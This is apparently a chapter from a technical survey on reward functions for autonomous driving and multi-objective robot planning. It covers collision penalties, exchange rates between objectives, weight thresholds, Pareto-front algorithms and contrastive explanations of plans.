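(For LeTS-Drive, the article prints −515.71 as the crash score, but this leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The −2,342 here follows from the full formula and agrees with the article's final figure of 1.02 km.)

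In seven of the nine, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked. These seven have no indifference point, because setting out scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain. One of the seven is a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road-safety standards.

This usually happens because the car earns points at every step for speed or progress but loses points for a collision only once. On the roundabout, a car at the best speed earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so it makes up for the collision in about a fifth of a second of driving.

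The CARLA formula gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. At that rate, wrecking the car is as bad as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The original software may have measured damage on a much wider scale than the 0-to-1 range that Knox and colleagues use, which would explain why the penalty is so small. Even so, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 500 points larger before staying parked scored better.

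A successful trip scores highest in all nine reward functions, so a car that can drive safely does better by driving safely than by crashing. But if a car can't drive safely, seven of the functions give it no reason to stay parked.

For the human comparison, Knox and colleagues used crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries and Deaths* (2017), which combines official US crash data with a survey of how far people drive. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the most crashes per mile. To roughly estimate the rate for a drunk teenager, Knox and colleagues multiplied that rate by 37, the estimated effect of a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08.

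None of the nine reward functions requires the car to drive more safely than this drunk teenager. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, would favour driving even if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. That ratio implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, and that 16- and 17-year-olds in general drive about 75,000 km.

The same formula gives the penalty needed to reach those levels. The penalty in the intersection task would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 for the indifference point to be 2,000 km per collision. A collision would then be as bad as six weeks of waiting, instead of 200 seconds.

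The comparison is rough. The human rates count only collisions reported to the police, and they average over all kinds of road, while a turn across an intersection is riskier than most stretches of the same length. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some speeds and path lengths, and they added up rewards without *discounting*, the common practice of counting later rewards for less. They invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the broad result to hold. The two functions that have an indifference point differ so much from human drivers that doubling or halving a path length would make little difference.

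### Why the penalties were so low, and later driving rewards

A designer could have a good reason to keep the collision penalty small. A car that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, and if crashes are heavily penalised, it may learn that standing still scores best and never get the practice it needs to improve. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that a car punished too heavily tends to wait for the episode to run out. The paper's formula subtracts 200 points for a collision. At the desired speed of 8 metres per second, the car earns about 7.9 points per step, so about 25 steps of driving offset a crash.

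Knox and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but think designers should solve it in training. They could start with a car that already drives tolerably well, or begin with a low collision penalty and raise it to the value they want as the car improves. The final reward function would then reflect the acceptable risk, and the lower penalties would serve only to help the car learn.

The papers in their sample date from about 2017 to 2020, so the counts describe research from that period and are not evidence about the cars companies now run on public roads. Some of the same practices appear in later papers, but these are individual cases, not a new survey.

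*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that existing safety standards for cars do not define safety in a way that designers could apply to a reward function. It also points out that a formula that penalises only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a careful drive. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025), the collision penalty is "heuristically chosen", which leaves it unclear what risk the penalty is meant to allow.

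*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision. The reward function for city driving with a motion planner, one of the seven that failed the first test, used the same two numbers. If these were the only terms and staying put scored 0, the indifference point would be a crash rate of 100/150, or two crashes in every three trips. The full formula has other terms, so the true figure will differ. One is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance to the destination, which would count heavily against a car that stays parked far away.

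Some designers penalize the risk of a collision as well as the collision itself. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), this cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic to 38.8%, from more than 60% with simpler versions of the reward. That is still very high, but it doesn't mean the reward function makes that much risk worthwhile, because the car may not have learned to do better. A safety claim needs both the indifference point, which depends only on the formula, and the collision rate, which also depends on the training.

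### Putting every objective in money

An exchange rate in seconds per collision is clearer than a weight, but people rarely think about collisions in seconds. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. A trip's score would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including passengers, other road users and the public. If an outcome has no market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay to get or avoid it.

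Government agencies already use an exchange rate between money and risk of death, called the *value of statistical life*, to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. It is based on how much people value small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to lower her risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

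Knox and colleagues say that attributes in the same currency can be added without weights. The price of each outcome still acts as a weight, but it has a fixed unit, so a designer can't make it look larger or smaller by rescaling the objective, and anyone can compare it with other prices. In the delivery robot user study mentioned earlier, participants received their priorities as a list of dollar costs.

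To price the objectives, the designer must also decide what each one covers. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs because the repair-cost term already includes them.

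### Objections to a price

Some harms have no agreed price. Knox and colleagues face this problem when they try to price breaking the law. The penalties include fines, time lost in court and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. The penalties also leave out harm to other people. Passengers' experience is just as hard to price. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if she was never in danger, and it is unclear what a designer should measure to capture that. For the delivery robot, privacy would be the hard thing to price. Willingness to pay rises with income, so a price based on it could make a rich passenger's minutes count for more than a poor pedestrian's safety.

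When a designer leaves out an objective because its exchange rate is hard to set, the rate becomes zero, and the car will sacrifice any amount of that objective for the smallest gain on another. By Knox and colleagues' count, which they acknowledge is subjective, all 10 of the reward functions they closely studied omitted at least one thing that matters in driving.

A constant rate may also be wrong for large losses. The robot that accepts a 2% risk of a collision to save one second will, at the same rate, accept a certain collision to save 51 seconds. Someone might agree to the first trade but refuse the second. The value of statistical life describes what people pay for small changes in risk, and hardly anyone would accept $11.6 million in return for certain death.

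Knox and colleagues give a milder example with two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway to their destination, while the other cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the total distance on average, so a formula with a constant reward per kilometre rates them equally. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, because half a journey is usually worth far less than half as much as a whole one.

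This objection applies to fixed weights in any unit. A designer who works in dollars can still make the second hour of delay cost more than the first, or give no credit for a ride that ends in the wrong place. The score is then no longer a weighted sum of kilometres and hours, so one exchange rate can't describe it. An explanation would have to give the rate for the size of the loss being explained.

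Finally, a stated price may offend people. An office worker who learns that the robot values staying out of her room at 40 cents may think the figure is too low, or that her privacy should not have a price.

The usual reply is that a weighted sum implies a price anyway. Once one objective has a value in money, the exchange rates fix the value of all the others. If a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent per second, then the collision penalty in the intersection formula, which equals 200 seconds, is worth $1. Isele and colleagues never wrote down that figure, but their formula trades collisions against time as if they had. With the penalty of 180,000 points, the same calculation gives $18,000.

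The reply is correct for weighted sums, but it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who rejects the trade altogether. The designer could meet her objection with a ban, removing every route through her room before the robot compares totals. The robot would then never go through the room, however much time that would save, but it also couldn't deliver the package when the only open route passes through the room.

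An implied price also may not be anyone's considered judgement. For eight of the driving papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the weights or terms of their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Isele and colleagues were among them, so it would be unfair to say they think a crash does a dollar's worth of harm.

Some terms in a reward function do not measure harm or benefit. At least 13 of the 19 publications used *reward shaping*, which gives the car points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. The highway formula in the table gives half a point for overtaking and subtracts 10 for a collision, so 20 overtakings cancel out one crash. Overtaking benefits nobody in itself, and the half point only encourages the car to keep moving. Before anyone converts such a formula into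 exchange rates, the designer has to say which terms stand for real outcomes and which only guide training. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none explicitly separated the two.

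## Which weights lead to which plan

The exchange rate between two objectives can take any value, but a robot with two routes has only two options, so many sets of weights lead to the same route. A user may learn more from knowing which weights would change the route than from knowing the robot's current weights.

### Regions and borders

On the two-route map, the robot takes the long route through location 4 when all three weights are a third. To see how close that choice was, let *x* be the weight on intrusiveness and split the rest equally between time and collisions. With the scores that Wohlrab and colleagues use, the short route's total is

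(0.147 + 0.5) × (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.323 × (1 − *x*)

and the long route's total is simply *x*, because it scores 1 on intrusiveness and 0 on everything else. The two totals are equal when *x* is about 0.244. Below that value the robot takes the short route, and above it the long one.

The robot drives one route at every weight from 0.05 to 0.24 and another at every weight from 0.25 to 0.95. The second route is 0.586 longer and has twice the collision cost, but its intrusiveness is 0 instead of 3.

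The robot's total changes smoothly across the border, where both routes score 0.244, even though its behaviour changes abruptly. Botros, Wilde and colleagues prove in *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* that the best achievable total is always continuous in the weights. So near a border, a very small change in the weights can send the robot through somebody's office even though the two routes score practically the same.

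The figure of 0.244 depends on splitting the remaining weight equally. In general, the robot takes the long route when

*w*(intrusiveness) > 0.147 × *w*(time) + 0.5 × *w*(collisions)

The border between the two routes lies at an intrusiveness weight of 0.128 if all the remaining weight goes to time, and at 0.333 if it all goes to collisions. This border is a line that divides the possible sets of weights into one region for each route. When intrusiveness has a weight of a third, the long route is better however the designer divides the rest, except for a tie when collisions get all of it.

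Larger maps have more regions, but each region is still *convex*, meaning it has no dents or holes. Because a plan's total is a weighted sum, a plan that is best under two sets of weights is also best under any blend of the two. A designer who has seen the robot take the same route at two settings can therefore rely on the settings in between to produce that route too.

### A threshold as an explanation

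The border lets the robot give a new kind of answer: "I took the long route because staying out of people's rooms has a weight of 0.333. I would have gone the other way if that weight had been below 0.244 and the other two had shared the rest equally." The sender learns what change in the weights would have changed the decision and how large it would have had to be.

A threshold on a weight, like the weight itself, depends on how the objectives are scaled. On the same map, with the remaining weight again split equally, the threshold is 0.5 if the designer rescales each objective to run from its best to its worst value, and 0.209 if she doesn't rescale them, so a user who hears "0.244" can't tell whether that is a lot.

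Converting the threshold into an exchange rate solves this. At the threshold, a point of intrusiveness is worth 0.86 units of distance, compared with 1.33 under the robot's actual weights. A private room counts for two points, so the robot could say, "Avoiding a private room is worth a detour of 2.67 units to me. If it had been worth less than 1.72, I would have taken the short route." This assumes that a semi-private room still counts half as much and that a unit of collision cost is still worth two units of distance.

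A threshold applies to one task only. As Botros and colleagues point out, a different start or goal can require a different set of weights to represent the options. A supervisor who learned that the threshold was 0.244 for one delivery should not expect the same threshold for the next. Knowing the threshold for one weight is also not enough to determine which weight a dissatisfied user should change.

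### Finding all the regions

With two routes, you can find the border by setting their totals equal. A real building may have far too many routes to compare in pairs. But the planner can find the best plan for any given weights, so the obvious approach is to run it with many weights and note where the best plan changes.

Running the planner at evenly spaced weights is inefficient. Some plans result from a wide range of weights, so many runs repeat them, while others result from a narrow range that may contain none of the chosen weights. Botros and colleagues show this for a vehicle that trades path length against discomfort, measured by how abruptly its acceleration changes. Evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical paths and left a large gap among the available trade-offs.

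A better approach is to find a *convex coverage set*, a set of plans that includes at least one best plan for every choice of weights. Diederik Roijers and colleagues developed *optimistic linear support*, which finds such a set by running the planner only for weights where a new plan could still improve on the known ones.

Suppose that the robot has three routes. One takes 1 minute and scores 9 points for intrusiveness, another takes 9 minutes and scores 1 point, and a third takes 4 minutes and scores 4 points. Let *w* be the weight on minutes and 1 − *w* the weight on points. The method doesn't know the routes in advance and proceeds as follows:

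1. It runs the planner with all the weight on minutes and gets (1, 9), whose total for any *w* is 9 − 8*w*. With all the weight on points it gets (9, 1), whose total is 1 + 8*w*.
2. These totals cross at *w* = 0.5, where both equal 5. The method runs the planner there and gets (4, 4), with a total of 4.
3. The new plan's total crosses the other two at *w* = 0.375 and *w* = 0.625. The planner finds nothing better at either point, so the search ends.

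After five runs, the method has found all three regions. The robot takes the 9-minute route when *w* is below 0.375, the 4-minute route when *w* is between 0.375 and 0.625, and the 1-minute route when *w* is above 0.625.

It can stop there because, as Botros and colleagues also prove, the best achievable total is *concave* when plotted against the weights, meaning that it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best known total is already a straight line, so if the planner has confirmed both ends, no undiscovered plan can do better in between.

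The method is called "optimistic" because, when several crossings remain to be checked, it first tries the one where a new plan could bring the largest possible improvement. In the example, concavity would have allowed a total as low as 1 at *w* = 0.5, which is 4 below the known total.

Some problems have so many regions that a complete list is impractical. For these, Botros and colleagues offer a shorter list that limits *regret*, the increase in a user's total when she gets a plan chosen for weights different from hers. If the list contained only the 1-minute and 9-minute routes, a user with *w* = 0.5 would get a total of 5 instead of 4, so her regret would be 1. Their algorithm repeatedly adds a plan where an upper bound on the regret is highest, and stops when the list reaches a set length or the bound is low enough. The designer can then state the most regret any user could have when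 choosing from the list. If she knows which weights users are likely to have, the algorithm can concentrate on those.

These methods assume that the planner finds the best plan for each set of weights. An approximate planner may return a plan that is worse for the given weights than one it already found for other weights, and the borders implied by its plans would then be unreliable. Botros and colleagues handle this by keeping every plan found so far and choosing the best of them for each set of weights, which makes the best known total concave again.

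### Walking from one plan to its neighbours

Optimistic linear support must solve a new planning problem for every set of weights it tries. The method in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) solves only one planning problem and then moves from plan to plan.

Their method relies on a result about neighbouring plans, which are plans whose weight regions share a border. Li and colleagues prove that two such plans almost always differ in a single state, meaning that the robot's instructions change in only one place. On the two-route map, both routes can follow the same instructions ("from 2 go to 3, from 3 go to 5, from 4 go to 5") except at location 1, where one plan sends the robot to 2 and the other to 4.

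The number of plans to check at each step is therefore small. With 8 states and 7 actions in each, there are about 5.8 million (7⁸) possible policies, but only 48 (8 × 6) differ from any given policy in exactly one state. The algorithm evaluates these, discards any that another one beats, and works out which of the rest are true neighbours on the Pareto front. It then repeats this for each new plan it finds.

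It also finds the parts of the front between the plans, which the robot can reach by choosing among the plans at random. With two objectives this is easy, because these parts are straight lines between neighbouring plans. With three, some plans are joined by flat faces and others only by edges, and a list of the plans alone doesn't show which.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on very small problems, with 5 or 8 states. With three objectives, it found every face of the Pareto front. With four, its running time stayed manageable as the problems grew slightly, while the running time of optimistic linear support rose sharply. The method requires a complete model of the task. The proof covers problems that discount later rewards and let the agent start in any state.

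The result about neighbours may be more useful for explanation than the saving in time. If crossing a border changes one instruction, the robot can say where its plan would change: "With slightly less weight on privacy, I would have turned right at location 1 instead of left, and done everything else by the same rules." The theorem allows exceptions, but these have zero probability if the costs and transition probabilities are arbitrary real numbers. A designer who gives every corridor a length of 1 creates exact ties, so exceptions may be more common on hand-made maps than a reader would expect from "almost always".

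### Plans that no weights can select

Now suppose that the third route is slower and more intrusive than before, at 6 minutes and 6 points. It is still Pareto-optimal, because the 1-minute route is worse on intrusiveness and the 9-minute route is worse on time. Many people would choose it as a reasonable compromise, but a robot that uses a weighted sum never will:

| Weight on minutes | Total for (1, 9) | Total for (9, 1) | Total for (6, 6) |
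|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 6 |

Whatever the weights, the compromise totals 6 and one of the other routes totals 5 or less. The compromise is therefore an *unsupported* plan, meaning it has no weight region. It would be chosen under some weights only if its minutes and points added up to less than 10, as they do for the (4, 4) route.

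If the designer gradually increases the weight on minutes, the robot switches straight from the 9-minute route to the 1-minute one at 0.5, however finely she adjusts the weight. If the sender asks why the robot didn't take the 6-minute route, it can't cite a threshold at which it would have. The robot would have to explain that its formula rules out this compromise at any weight, which is a criticism of the formula and not of the weights.

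Optimistic linear support would miss the compromise plan. It would run the planner at both extremes and at 0.5, find nothing below 5, and stop. To know that such a plan exists, the designer has to compare plans on each objective separately instead of by their totals.

### Tossing a coin

The robot could also toss a coin before each trip to choose between the 1-minute and 9-minute routes. Its trips would then average 5 minutes and 5 points, which is better than the compromise on both objectives.

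Unsupported plans are not a problem if the agent can choose at random and only average results matter. Li and colleagues show that, in the problems they study, the average results of all policies then form a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. Every Pareto-optimal point on this shape is best for some set of weights. A plan such as (6, 6) lies inside the shape, and tossing a coin to choose between two other plans gives better results on average.

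But no single trip under the coin toss takes 5 minutes and causes 5 points of disturbance. If the sender needs the package within 7 minutes, the compromise always delivers it on time, while the coin toss delivers it late half the time. The office workers could also complain about the coin toss, because the robot would disturb them at the full 9 points half the time. Someone with one urgent package has no reason to prefer the coin toss, though it may be reasonable for someone who runs a hundred deliveries a day and cares only about the average.

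The coin toss is also awkward to explain. If someone asked the robot why it was late, it could only say that the coin came up tails and that the delays average out over many trips.

### Minimising the worst objective

The *weighted maximum*, or *Chebyshev scalarisation*, can select the compromise without a coin toss. The robot scores each plan by its largest weighted objective, rather than by the sum, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. With equal weights, the largest value is 9 for the 1-minute and 9-minute routes but 6 for the compromise, so the robot takes the compromise.

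Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, study the weighted maximum for robot planning. They draw on an established result from optimisation theory: for every Pareto-optimal plan, some set of weights makes the weighted maximum select it. A weighted sum is only guaranteed to do this when the costs are convex, and obstacles break that condition. Paths to the left and right of a pillar may both be good, but the path halfway between them hits the pillar.

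The new rule still has thresholds. In the example, the robot takes the compromise when the weight on minutes is between 0.4 and 0.6. It takes the 1-minute route above 0.6 and the 9-minute route below 0.4.

Exchange rates no longer apply, however. Only the largest weighted objective counts, so the robot gives no credit for improving any other. It would rate a route of 6 minutes and no intrusion exactly the same as one of 6 minutes and 6 points. To avoid such ties, Wilde and colleagues add a small multiple of the ordinary sum:

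*C* = max(*w*₁*J*₁, …, *wₙJₙ*) + *ρ*(*J*₁ + … + *Jₙ*)

where *ρ* is a very small positive number. The tie-break can decide the outcome. On the two-route map, if the designer divides each cost by its largest value and weights the objectives equally, both routes have a worst cost of 1. The robot then takes the long route because its three costs add up to 2 instead of 2.35.

A robot that uses a weighted sum can explain its route by saying that a gain in privacy outweighed a loss of time, but one that uses a weighted maximum would have to say that its route's highest weighted cost was lower than any other route's. The second explanation may be easier to understand, but a user can't work out from it how many minutes a point of intrusiveness is worth, because that depends on which objective currently has the highest weighted cost.

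Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated problems. In the first, a robot has to pass two obstacles on a path that is short but stays far from them. In the second, a car with four objectives (heading, lane position, speed and distance) shares a three-lane road with a human driver. In the other two, a robot moves through a network of 1,000 points and trades path length against closeness to obstacles. One of these two problems adds up closeness along the whole path, while the other counts only the robot's nearest approach to an obstacle.

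For each problem and rule, they drew 200 random sets of weights and counted the clearly different plans that resulted. After rescaling the objectives, they also measured the largest gap, the greatest distance from any point on the Pareto front to the nearest plan found.

| Problem | Different plans, sum | Different plans, maximum | Largest gap, sum | Largest gap, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
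| Driving | 22 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Network, summed closeness | 11 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Network, nearest approach | 6 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The weighted maximum produced more plans and left smaller gaps than the weighted sum on all four problems. In the obstacle problem, 200 sets of weights produced only 9 different plans under the weighted sum, which shows that a wide range of weights can lead to the same plan.

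The size of the gain depended on the measure. Wilde and colleagues also report *coverage*, the share of possible outcomes that are worse than at least one of the plans found. It rose from 0.49 to 0.65 in the obstacle problem but only from 0.95 to 0.97 in the driving problem. Even so, they found that the weighted sum's driving plans were variations on a few types of path, while the weighted maximum gave more nuanced plans. All the experiments were simulations, and no users judged whether they would want the extra plans.

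The rule also makes planning harder. With a weighted sum, the planner can keep only the route to each location with the lowest sum. With a weighted maximum it can't, because the objective that turns out worst may depend on the rest of the journey. Suppose two partial routes reach the same junction with scores of (3, 1) and (1, 4) on two equally weighted objectives, where lower is better. The first looks better, since its worst score is 3 and the second's is 4. But if the rest of the journey adds (4, 0), the totals become (7, 1) and (5, 4), and the second route is better, with a worst score of 5 instead of 7.

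Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem on networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their own algorithm finds the best route but may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A faster version keeps only a limited number of partial routes per location. On a network of 2,000 points, keeping 50 per location gave routes that scored within 0.1% of the best. This took just under 3 seconds, about 250 times as long as ordinary route planning. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the time to less than half a second.

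A designer who uses the weighted maximum still has to choose the weights, and Wilde and colleagues list finding suitable ones as a remaining challenge.

### When there are too many plans to list

A list of hundreds of policies, each with an instruction for every state, is harder to read than a list of three routes with their weight regions. Wohlrab and colleagues therefore treat the plans as data and summarise them statistically in a five-step pipeline.

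A program samples evenly spread combinations of weights and uses PRISM, a tool for analysing probabilistic models, to compute the best policy for each.

**Turning plans into a table.** Each policy becomes a row that lists its weights, its costs and what the robot does in each state. One version of the table records actions as categories, such as "move to location 12", and the other records them as numbers, such as the distance driven from each location. The program drops columns that are the same in every row, and an expert decides which of the remaining columns matter.

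*Principal component analysis* finds the combination of columns in the numerical table along which the rows differ most, then the next most important combination, and so on. The first two combinations can be used as axes to plot the plans on a flat page. *Multiple correspondence analysis* does the same for categories. Used with either method, *k-means clustering* sorts the plans into a chosen number of groups, with each plan in the group whose average is closest to it.

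**Selecting variables.** An expert looks at the plots and picks the weights and decisions that best distinguish the groups.

A learning algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights that predicts what the robot does in a given state. The cut-off values in these questions are estimates of the borders between weight regions.

#### The delivery robot on a larger map

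The first test used a map with 69 locations and 194 connections between them. Sixteen of the locations were private and 14 were semi-private. Wohlrab and colleagues assigned privacy levels and obstacles at random and computed policies for 215 combinations of weights.

The weight on intrusiveness accounted for more of the differences between plans than the other two weights. When it was high, the robot entered fewer private areas but had more expected collisions and longer trips. When the weight on collisions was high, the robot intruded more, so it was avoiding obstacles by driving through people's rooms. A designer could not have predicted this from the formula alone, because it depends on where the obstacles and rooms are.

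The clustering produced four groups, which Wohlrab and colleagues named by hand. Of the 215 plans, 34.9% were in the collision-avoiding group, 34.4% in the intrusion-avoiding group, 17.7% in the fast group and 13% in the balanced group. The groups were well separated and agreed fairly closely with a manual sorting of the plans.

The decision tree was then applied to location 11, one location where the groups differed. With a high weight on intrusiveness and a low one on collisions, the robot goes from there to location 13, which is public. With intermediate weights, such as 0.3 for intrusiveness, 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for time, it goes to location 12, which is private. With a low weight on intrusiveness and a high one on time, it doesn't pass through location 11 at all. An office worker in room 12 could use this result directly, since it shows which priorities bring the robot into her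 room.

#### The drone fleet

The second test used DARTSim, which simulates a fleet of drones flying over five segments of terrain. The fleet has only two objectives, finding targets and not being shot down. It can change altitude, fly in loose or tight formation, and switch electronic countermeasures on or off. Flying in tight formation with countermeasures on makes the fleet safer but more likely to miss targets. Wohlrab and colleagues sampled 200 combinations of weights on the two objectives.

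The decision tree for one state in the second segment, at altitude 3, gave these rules:

| Weight on avoiding destruction | What the fleet does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Descends by two levels |
| 0.82 to 0.91 | Flies on at the same altitude |
| 0.91 and above | Climbs by one level |

Wohlrab and colleagues call the plans produced by survival weights below 0.82 risk-takers. A commander who set the weights at 0.8 for survival and 0.2 for targets would probably expect a cautious fleet from the weights alone, but she would get the same bold descent as with a survival weight of 0.1. She can see this in the table of thresholds.

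The tree also shows that sampling can miss behaviours that occur only in a narrow range of weights. Its percentages imply a fourth behaviour, a descent by one level, which occurred in about one of the 200 samples, just above the first threshold. Wohlrab and colleagues leave it out of their summary. A slightly coarser sample could have missed it. Optimistic linear support would find a region however narrow it is, and with only two objectives it could also have calculated the borders exactly.

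#### How much the summaries keep

Wohlrab and colleagues kept only the first two components and measured how much of the *variance*, the overall variation among the plans in the table, remained. They also counted how many columns still mattered.

| | Variance retained | Columns before | Columns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, principal components | 74.67% | 22 | 20 |
| Robot, correspondence analysis | 77.81% | 35 | 25 |
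| Drones, principal components | 65.3% | 16 | 15 |
| Drones, correspondence analysis | 56.09% | 80 | 35 |

For the drones, the correspondence analysis removed more than half of the columns but also lost nearly 44% of the variation. The principal component analysis removed hardly any columns in either system. These percentages describe the table and don't measure how well anyone understands the robot's trade-offs. A plot that retains 75% of the variance could still leave out the one decision that a user cares about.

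The three weights always add up to 1, so when one rises the others must fall on average, whatever the map looks like. Wohlrab and colleagues observe that the weights correlate negatively with each other and conclude that people have to decide which objective to prioritise, but this pattern comes from the method itself. The correlations between weights and costs are better evidence of a trade-off.

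The group sizes need similar care because they are shares of the sampled weights, not of the situations in which the robot will work. In the drone test, the three groups contained 81.5%, 9.5% and 9% of the plans, which mostly reflects the widths of the three weight ranges. The shares also depend on how the designer scales the objectives. On the two-route map, the long route is the best choice for 58% of all possible weights when she divides by the largest cost, but for only 25% when she rescales each objective to run from its best value to its worst. The number of groups can also depend on how the program records the actions. For the drones, the categorical table suggested three groups and the numerical table suggested five.

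All the plans in the pipeline also come from weighted sums. If the larger map contains an unsupported compromise like the 6-minute route, none of the four groups will include it, and readers won't be able to tell from the plots that it exists.

Generating the robot's plans took 43 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and producing the plots took another 20. Planning time would rise quickly with more objectives. In steps of 0.05, there are 231 ways to divide the weight among three objectives and 10,626 among five. Generating the plans for five objectives would take about 35 minutes at the same speed. Wohlrab and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse sample and adding more weights near the thresholds.

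They evaluated whether the method could produce explanations for the two systems and how much information it preserved, but they did not test it on users. They also went through a published collection of 24 example systems, including the drone fleet, and worked out on paper what data the method would need for them. They acknowledge that reading the plots takes expertise and that untrained people may find them hard to understand. They see the method as a way to train the people who set the weights, not as something a robot would run during a delivery. The thresholds from the decision trees are easier to put into plain words than the plots, but whether they would help an office worker or a drone commander predict what the machine does is still unknown.

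## Comparing the chosen plan with the plans it rejected

A sender who asks why the robot took a long route probably has a shorter one in mind and wants to know why the robot didn't take it. A *contrastive explanation* answers her by comparing the robot's plan with that particular alternative, rather than listing every plan it could have followed.

### The questions people ask about plans

In 2017 Fox, Long and Magazzeni identified "why" questions as important for a planning program to answer. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, then checked whether people ask them. Fifteen people with no background in planning watched three animations, one of trucks and aeroplanes delivering packages, one of a robot placing objects on a grid, and one of a family crossing a river by boat. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were "why"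 questions and 11 were "what" or "how" questions. Krarup and colleagues counted 151 of the 168 (89.9%) as contrastive questions that their categories covered.

That percentage depends on a broad definition of "contrastive". The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included some action, and the researchers read each one as if it ended with "rather than leaving it out". Another 35 asked why the plan used one action rather than another. The instructions for two of the animations also limited participants to questions about decisions in the plan, though 65 of the 67 questions about the other animation were "why" questions.

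Krarup and colleagues' system answers such a question by turning it into a constraint, for example that the plan must use truck 2. The system then adds the constraint to the planning problem, has the planner solve the new problem, and compares the new plan with the original. If the new plan is better, Krarup and colleagues think the system should tell the user. If each plan is better on a different objective, they recommend showing how the differences between the plans affect the score. However, their interface highlights only the actions that differ, so users have to work out the consequences themselves.

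### Describing the objectives in words

When a robot has several objectives, the sender needs to compare the consequences of its possible plans. In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) proposed a way to generate that comparison automatically. Two years later, they published the full method with the user study mentioned earlier. The method compares whole plans, unlike those in the next section, which split the value of a single action by objective.

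The designer first has to describe the task in terms that people use. In an ordinary MDP, the cost of a step is only a number. Sukkerd and colleagues also require a record of where the number comes from. Each location has a label for its type of area, and each movement has a distance and an obstacle density (none, sparse or dense). Formulas calculate the objectives from these labels, and a small vocabulary supplies the words for them. The wording depends on how the designer measures the objective:

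| Kind of measure | Example | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | An expected number, such as 0.8 |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | An amount with its unit, such as 10 minutes |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | The number of locations at each level, such as five "non-intrusive" and two "somewhat intrusive" |

Zhan and Cao (2019), in *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, omitted this step. They used nearly the same sentence pattern for a simulated four-legged robot but filled it with raw reward values. The resulting explanation is that the robot could have lowered its "Rctrl" from −5.025 to −8.236, but that this would also have lowered its "Rsurv" by 45.045. A lay reader can't tell what the robot would have done differently, or even whether −8.236 means more effort or less.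 Zhan and Cao did not test the sentences on people.

### Searching for an alternative

To find plans for comparison, Sukkerd and colleagues' program takes each objective in turn and searches for a plan that improves it by a set amount while worsening the others as little as possible. Suppose the robot's plan takes 10 minutes and the designer asks for an improvement of 2 minutes. The program solves the planning problem again with expected travel time limited to 8 minutes. It keeps the robot's weights on collisions and intrusiveness but makes the weight on time very small, since the limit already ensures the 2-minute improvement. The small weight makes the program choose the faster of two plans that are equally good on the other objectives.

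If no other plan does better on an objective, the robot tells the user that its plan is the best possible in that respect. On the two-route map, the long route is already the least intrusive, so the program searches only for a shorter plan and a safer plan. Both searches find the short route.

Sukkerd and colleagues express the search as a *linear program*, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the numbers *x*(*s*, *a*), each of which is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the cost of that step under the adjusted weights, and *q*(*s*, *a*) the amount it adds to the objective that the program is trying to improve. The program then has to

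minimise Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) while keeping Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *θ*

where the sums cover all states and actions, and *θ* is the limit, 8 minutes in the example. Further equations make the numbers describe a possible journey. The robot has to leave the start once more than it enters it, enter a goal once, and leave every other state as often as it enters it. On the two-route map, *x* is 1 for each move on the chosen route and 0 for all other moves. A distance limit of 3.9 rules out the long route, whose length is 4.

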